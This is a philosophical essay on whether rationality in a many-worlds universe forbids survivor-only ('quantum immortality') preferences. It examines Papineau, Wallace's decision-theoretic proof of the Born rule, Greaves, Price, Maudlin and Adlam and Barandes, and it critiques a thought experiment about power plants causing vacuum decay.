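Nobody has shown that rationality requires total, selfish or survivor-only preferences. David Wallace's proof is the strongest attempt to limit what a rational agent may prefer in a branching world. An agent with survivor-only preferences must violate one of the proof's axioms, while an agent with total preferences, or a self-regarding agent with a fixed death constant, can satisfy them all. But the proof doesn't determine how bad it is to be dead, and critics still dispute whether many-worlds can justify weighting branches at all.

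### Papineau's two premises

Papineau was answering Peter J. Lewis, who had imagined a gamble with an even chance of sudden death. Declining it carried a significant risk of a penalty that was unpleasant but not fatal. Lewis argued that many-worlds tells you to accept, because your only successor will be unharmed. Papineau replied that the conclusion depends on which of two premises you adopt:

1. A rational agent weighs the good and bad results that a choice will bring to her successors.
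2. A rational agent weighs the good and bad outcomes in all her future branches, including any branch where she has no successor.

The first premise implies that you should take the gamble. On the second, the branch in which you die also matters, so if death is bad enough, you should risk the penalty instead.

Papineau's main argument for the second premise is that it always gives the same advice as ordinary thinking, even when your life is at stake. Papineau also finds no good reason to prefer the first. One possible reason is that only experiences have value, so a branch without any can't matter. But it makes sense to care whether your secret garden will flourish after your death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if your future experiences are valuable, a future without them is worse by comparison. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that giving death a value of zero settles the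 matter, but not to an agent who refuses to compare the two futures, as the survivor-only agent does.

Another possible reason is that fatal branches don't exist. On some theories, conscious minds divide the quantum state into branches, so there are no branches without minds and the two premises coincide. Papineau accepts that you would then have no reason to decline. But most Everettians think branches form through decoherence, a physical process that stops them interfering with one another and doesn't need an observer. Papineau also points out that, if minds created branches, an action likely to destroy all sentient life would pose no danger.

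Agreement with ordinary thinking gives us some reason to start from the second premise, but it doesn't make the first irrational. Papineau suggests that our attitudes to risk evolved because they served our ancestors' interests, so we should be suspicious of a theory on which very different attitudes would have served them much better. But evolution favours attitudes that lead people to have many descendants, and an immortalist can deny that having descendants was what mattered to our ancestors. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* concedes that the second premise is more conventional, but adds that it would be surprising if a discovery as radical as many-worlds left all our decisions unchanged.

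### What Deutsch and Wallace derive

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational believer in many-worlds must treat squared amplitudes as if they were probabilities, which is known as the Born rule. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed the argument into a theorem, which concludes that a rational agent has a utility function over possible rewards and always prefers the act with the highest average utility, weighted by measure.

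The theorems of classical decision theory show that a rational agent bets according to *some* set of probabilities, but they allow her to be 99 per cent confident that a fair coin will land heads. Philosophers usually add the assumption that she should match her confidence to the known chances. Wallace claims to prove, rather than assume, that her confidence should match the weights of the branches.

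Some of the axioms only describe what the agent can do, such as splitting her branch into parts of any chosen weights or erasing the record of a measurement. Others restrict what she may prefer. Besides having a consistent ranking of her options, she must meet these conditions:

- *Diachronic consistency*: if her future self in each branch would prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it now as well.
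- *Branching indifference*: she doesn't care about branching as such, so a measurement that splits her without changing any successor's reward makes no difference to her.
- *State supervenience*: she cares only about the physical state that an act produces, however anyone describes the act.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change to her options doesn't reverse a definite preference.

Wallace's example shows how these work together. In one game, you win a prize in two thirds of the measure and nothing in the rest. In another, you win the same prize in two of three branches of equal measure. Why should you value the games equally?

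1. In the first game, the winner could make a further measurement that splits her branch into two equal parts, with the prize in both. By branching indifference, she doesn't mind whether she does so.
2. By diachronic consistency, you don't mind now whether she will do so.
3. With the extra measurement, the first game also has three branches of equal measure and prizes in two of them. Once the winners and losers erase the other details, both games leave the same physical state.
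4. By state supervenience, you must value them equally.

Similar steps show that only the total measure of each reward matters. Wallace then fixes the utilities by asking what measure of the best reward, with the worst reward elsewhere, would be as good as getting an intermediate reward for certain.

The same axioms exclude counting branches equally. Suppose you get a reward worth *r* in one of two branches. If you count the branches equally, this is worth *r*/2. If the winner then makes another measurement, two of the three branches contain the reward, and the value rises to 2*r*/3. So you would want her to make a measurement that she regards as pointless. Wallace adds that branching is continuous and happens everywhere, so there is no exact number of branches to count, and an agent who cared about the number could never act on her preference.

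*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that an earlier version of the argument had only one substantial assumption, that outcomes of equal squared amplitude are equally likely, and that this already amounted to the Born rule. The later proof derives this assumption as a theorem, so critics have to examine the axioms behind it. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) lists David Albert, Adrian Kent, Tim Maudlin and Huw Price among those who remain unconvinced.

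The philosopher Alastair Wilson is sympathetic to the argument, but in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2013) he calls branching indifference its most problematic premise and thinks it needs support from metaphysics. Most philosophers treat the whole branching universe as one possible world. Wilson proposes that each branch is its own possible world, and argues that the physics allows either view. If he is right, the agent who averages over her copies should do so within each branch, which restores her ordinary reason to refuse lethal gambles. But Wilson recommends the view for its theoretical usefulness, so an averager who rejects it hasn't misunderstood the physics.

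### Measure as a degree of caring

"Probability" is an odd name for these weights if every outcome happens. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, instead interprets the measure of a branch as the degree to which a rational agent cares about it. Suppose Alice is about to measure a particle's spin. Greaves argues that she has nothing to be uncertain about, because she already knows that one of her successors will see up and another will see down. She still needs a way to balance their interests. Some Everettians disagree and think she should feel uncertain which result she will see.

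Greaves follows Parfit in thinking that we have reason to care about any future person who is suitably continuous with us, so someone with several successors should care about all of them. Greaves admits that this doesn't settle how much weight each should get, or how to choose between acts that lead to different numbers of successors. Suppose you hate olives. If you sign a form, your successor who sees up will have to eat some, and the one who sees down will get chocolate. If you don't sign, nobody eats anything. Caring about both successors doesn't settle whether you should sign.

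Greaves thinks we should accept the Born rule as "something of a primitive". On that view, the theorem shows that caring by measure is coherent, but it doesn't give someone who cares in another way a reason to change.

Greaves writes both of caring about future branches and of caring about future selves. These are normally equivalent, because every branch contains a self, but they differ in a lethal gamble. If the agent cares about branches, half of her concern stays with a fatal branch of measure one half, and she needs a value for what happens there. If she cares about selves, nobody in that branch can receive that half. She can leave it unused, as Mallah would, since lost measure doesn't move to the survivors, or she can give the survivor all of her concern, as the survivor-only agent does. Parfit's reason for caring about successors doesn't favour either choice.

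### Where death strains the proof

Wallace also describes the agent's options in terms of future selves. These selves receive the rewards, and diachronic consistency compares their preferences. So before we can apply the theorem to a lethal gamble, we have to decide whether being dead is a possible reward.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that the dispute is entirely about this decision. The theorem starts from a set of rewards and derives how a rational agent should weigh them. An immortalist denies that oblivion belongs in the set when an agent is thinking only of her own experiences, so the proof "begins too late" to refute the immortalist. The paper notes that Wallace himself, in a 2012 book, didn't claim to have a knock-down argument against this position.

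If death belongs in the set, the theorem gives it a fixed utility, and no fixed utility can reproduce survivor-only choices. But leaving it out doesn't fully protect the survivor-only agent, because she can come into conflict with a later self while both are alive. In an invented case, a quantum coin gives her a life worth 10 on heads and a life worth 1 on tails. On tails, she then chooses between a safe option and one that lowers her welfare to 0.9 and has the unintended side effect of a vacuum bubble that leaves only a tenth of the tails measure alive.

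On tails, she prefers the safe option, because 1 is more than 0.9. Before the toss, the safe option gives an average of 5.5, while the dangerous one gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0.9}{0.55} \approx 9.17.$$

She therefore wants her unlucky successor to choose the dangerous option, although it offers that successor nothing by her own standards. This violates diachronic consistency, as did the survivor-only agent's reversal of her choice after the toss in the earlier case. Both violations can be shown without asking what the dead would prefer.

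Albert jokingly proposed that an agent should care more about branches in which she is fatter, because there is more of her there. Wallace makes the same objection to this proposal, since the agent would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to diet, whether or not they agreed. He argues that if such conflicts between agents and their successors were widespread, nobody could carry out a plan, because people in a branching world split constantly.

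A survivor-only agent might reply that her conflicts arise only when a choice affects who survives. Wallace allows that isolated conflicts occur, as when someone asks a friend to stop her ordering a third glass of wine, but says we don't usually consider them rational. The agent's conflicts would also be more common than she suggests, because almost everything we do slightly changes our risk of sudden death. Most would still be too small to stop her planning. And anyone who agrees with DiGiovanni that an earlier self has no authority over a later one can reject the axiom altogether. The proof shows that survivor-only preferences have a drawback, but an agent may be willing to accept it.

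Accepting every axiom doesn't guarantee prudence either. An agent who counts death as a "reward" can give it any fixed value, including one high enough that she accepts a lethal gamble. The axioms also don't settle whether she should care about other people, since a reward can include their welfare or leave it out.

### Caring about how outcomes are spread

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects to Wallace's approach on more general grounds. In many-worlds, all the outcomes are real, and people can have preferences about anything real. An agent might therefore care about the whole pattern of outcomes across branches, in which case a rule that adds up the value of each branch separately may be wrong for her.

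In Price's example, a shark bites off a swimmer's right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of the left leg and attach it, and the swimmer gladly accepts the small risks of surgery. The swimmer then learns that the clinic will copy their whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. The operation now seems much less attractive. Price reports that learning the other ward is in another branch, even one with very low measure, doesn't make it more attractive.

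In a single world, we can ignore an unlikely bad outcome because we are confident nobody will suffer it. In a branching world, somebody does suffer it, and low measure doesn't make the pain unreal. Price thinks a reasonable person might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum, or might accept many small losses to guarantee that one successor wins a fortune. She might even accept having fewer successors so that the remaining ones have better lives, as in a lethal gamble.

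Greaves replies that dividing benefits between your own successors differs from dividing them between separate people, because all the successors are you. Price answers that decision theory is about what matters to the agent when she chooses, not about who will be around later. Someone on her deathbed can sensibly compare futures she won't see. This answer also works against the immortalist, because the lack of a successor in a branch gives an agent no reason to leave that branch out of her calculation, though she may leave it out if she prefers.

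Wallace replies that the theorem already allows much of what Price wants. An agent horrified by bad outcomes can give them a very low utility and so refuse many gambles that others accept. If she would refuse even the tiniest measure of a terrible outcome, her preferences violate continuity, although Wallace says a version of the theorem with infinite utilities could accommodate her.

This reply covers people who hate bad outcomes, but not people who hate inequality. Price imagines a parent who can leave \$1,000 to each of seven children, or \$1,100 to six of them and \$1,000 to the seventh. Many parents would choose equal shares, although nobody does worse under the other plan. If the children are replaced by seven successors in branches of equal measure, no utility function that values each branch separately and increases with money can rank equal shares higher. Wallace could answer that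 the agent would again be at odds with her future selves, because each of the six would want the extra \$100 when the time came. They would want it if they cared only about their own branches, but they would turn it down if they inherited her dislike of inequality.

Maudlin's best-known example involves a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time, and uses a quantum coin to study one in each branch. Wallace, who credits the example to a 2004 seminar by Adam Elga, asks what would stop the historian from switching to physics if the student liked physics better. Switching wouldn't harm the physicist in the other branch. If the historian would switch, the student's preferences aren't consistent over time. If the historian wouldn't, "history chosen by the coin" is a better reward than "history", and the theorem can treat it as a separate reward.

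Maudlin published his criticisms in a 2014 review of *The Emergent Multiverse*, where Wallace makes his case at greater length. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies more bluntly to the student example, arguing that each successor studies only one subject, so a student who longs for both shouldn't be satisfied. The paper borrows this reply from Carroll, who holds that one successor's gains don't compensate another for her losses. But Carroll uses the same principle against lethal gambles. An immortalist who accepts it for the student but rejects it for the gambler has to say that people who die suddenly don't lose anything, which is the point in dispute.

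### Can many-worlds justify the weights at all?

The arguments so far concern how to use the measures. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that many-worlds can't justify treating those measures as probabilities at all. They consider three possible justifications.

A theorist who made the Born rule a basic law would be assigning probabilities by axiom to branches, which emerge from the quantum state and aren't basic themselves. Adlam and Barandes compare this to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then adding an axiom that they are yellow.

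A theorist could instead derive the rule from symmetries or from principles of rational choice. Adlam and Barandes compare the appeal to symmetry to looking at a round dartboard when nobody is throwing darts. We can infer where a dart is likely to land from the board's symmetry only if the throws are symmetrical too, and in many-worlds nothing selects one branch as the outcome. They also argue that the natural reason to obey the principles of rational choice, that doing so makes success more probable, assumes the notion of probability that the proof is supposed to supply. Some branches contain what they call Costanza agents, who, like the character in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, succeed by doing the opposite of what good sense recommends. We can't dismiss these agents as improbable before we have justified the weights.

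They give a similar answer to the argument that anyone who ignores the Born rule can be led into bets that are certain to lose. In some branches the opponent never makes the bets, so the loss isn't certain.

The remaining option is to expect the Born rule to hold in future because it has held so far. In a single world, this works if nature is uniform, and we can hope that it is. In a branching world, every possible future follows every past, so Adlam and Barandes conclude that nature can't be uniform in the required way.

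Papineau argued in 1996 that many-worlds is no worse off than ordinary physics in explaining why we should act on chances, because philosophers have no agreed explanation for a single world either. Price disagrees, and compares probability to a map made for finding water. We need no further reason to use probabilities when we are uncertain, just as a thirsty person needs no further reason to use the map. On Price's view, an Everettian first has to find something for probabilities to guide us through, since she knows that every outcome will occur.

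An agent can avoid part of this challenge by treating the weights as expressing how much she cares about each branch. Adlam and Barandes point out that if a theorist simply declares that we should match our beliefs to the Born rule, a sceptic can decline. That is a problem for a principle meant to bind everyone, but the agent's preference doesn't have to bind anyone else. Their point about evidence is harder to avoid. We believe quantum theory because experimental results match the Born rule, and if the weights only express what somebody cares about, it isn't clear why those results should support the theory. Greaves recognises this too, and says that many-worlds needs its weights both to guide action and to make the theory testable.

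The objection is also a problem for the immortalist, because she needs a reason to believe in many-worlds and uses the weights to compare her survivors' prospects. Without the weights, she could say that somebody will wake up tomorrow, but not that this person will probably be well or that one gamble offers better average welfare than another. Switching to the big-world version of her argument wouldn't help, because Adlam and Barandes expect similar trouble for probabilities in a cosmological multiverse.

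### The civilisation that gets used to vacuum decay

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* grants the weights and argues that the dispute about lethal gambles is about values. An axiom requiring rational agents to value every branch, added only to defeat immortalism, would fit badly with many-worlds, which philosophers like Carroll and Wallace favour partly because it assumes so little. Calling immortalists irrational because they often fail to survive would also beg the question, since they value surviving somewhere rather than in as many branches as possible. If there is no fact about which attitude is correct, the paper suggests choosing the one people could live with.

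The story of the power plants is meant to show which one that is. Once the scientists agree that the plants have been destroying most branches all along, those who reject immortalism are terrified and want the plants stopped. But the world still looks like a stable utopia, and the terror fades. Nobody acts, because closing the plants at once would bring famine and war, and closing them gradually seems inconsistent when each hour brings almost certain destruction. Some people become resigned, others convert to immortalism, and a new generation grows up with it, until only a few supposed fanatics still worry. The paper admits that immortalism wins for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because it has the better argument.

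The main weakness of the story is that its evidence comes only from survivors. Suppose the plants halve the measure of living people every year, a much lower death rate than in the story. After twenty years, less than a millionth of the original measure still contains living people. They all have a lifetime's experience of safety, as they would whether or not the plants were worth building. Using their calm to judge the plants means ignoring the branches without survivors, which is the attitude the story is supposed to support.

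Their calm doesn't depend on many-worlds either. In a single chancy world, a civilisation that had survived by extraordinary luck would also get used to the danger, yet the immortalist agrees that it should close the plants. Being able to live calmly with a risk doesn't amount to a reason to keep taking it. Suppose that life with the plants is worth 10 a year and life without them is worth 5. Over the next ten years, closing the plants gives each person 50. If the plants keep running, the measure of survivors halves each year, and the total is 10 × (½ + ¼ + … + 1/1,024), or just under 10. So someone who gives death a value of zero should want to close the plants, however calm she feels.

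The paper anticipates some of this. It concedes that most successors of a person who rejects immortalism are dead and have no preferences, so it is unclear whether the survivors' change of mind violates diachronic consistency. It takes this as a sign that Wallace's axioms don't apply straightforwardly to survival. It also considers the suggestion that the survivors are freak observers with misleading evidence, and replies that perhaps we are the ones at a disadvantage, since we have never lived through anything similar. It adds that if there is no truth about which attitude is right, nobody's evidence can be misleading about it. But then the survivors' experience gives them no special authority either.

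Normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual, might also explain their calm. The paper answers that we can treat the calm as a "revealed preference", which shows what people value when they have to live with a danger. But choices reveal preferences best when people have real alternatives, and the story is written so that the plants are almost impossible to stop. The resigned characters still think they should expect to die, so their inaction doesn't show that they have stopped valuing the lost branches. The one time the story records people's views before they have had years to adapt, many want the plants closed.
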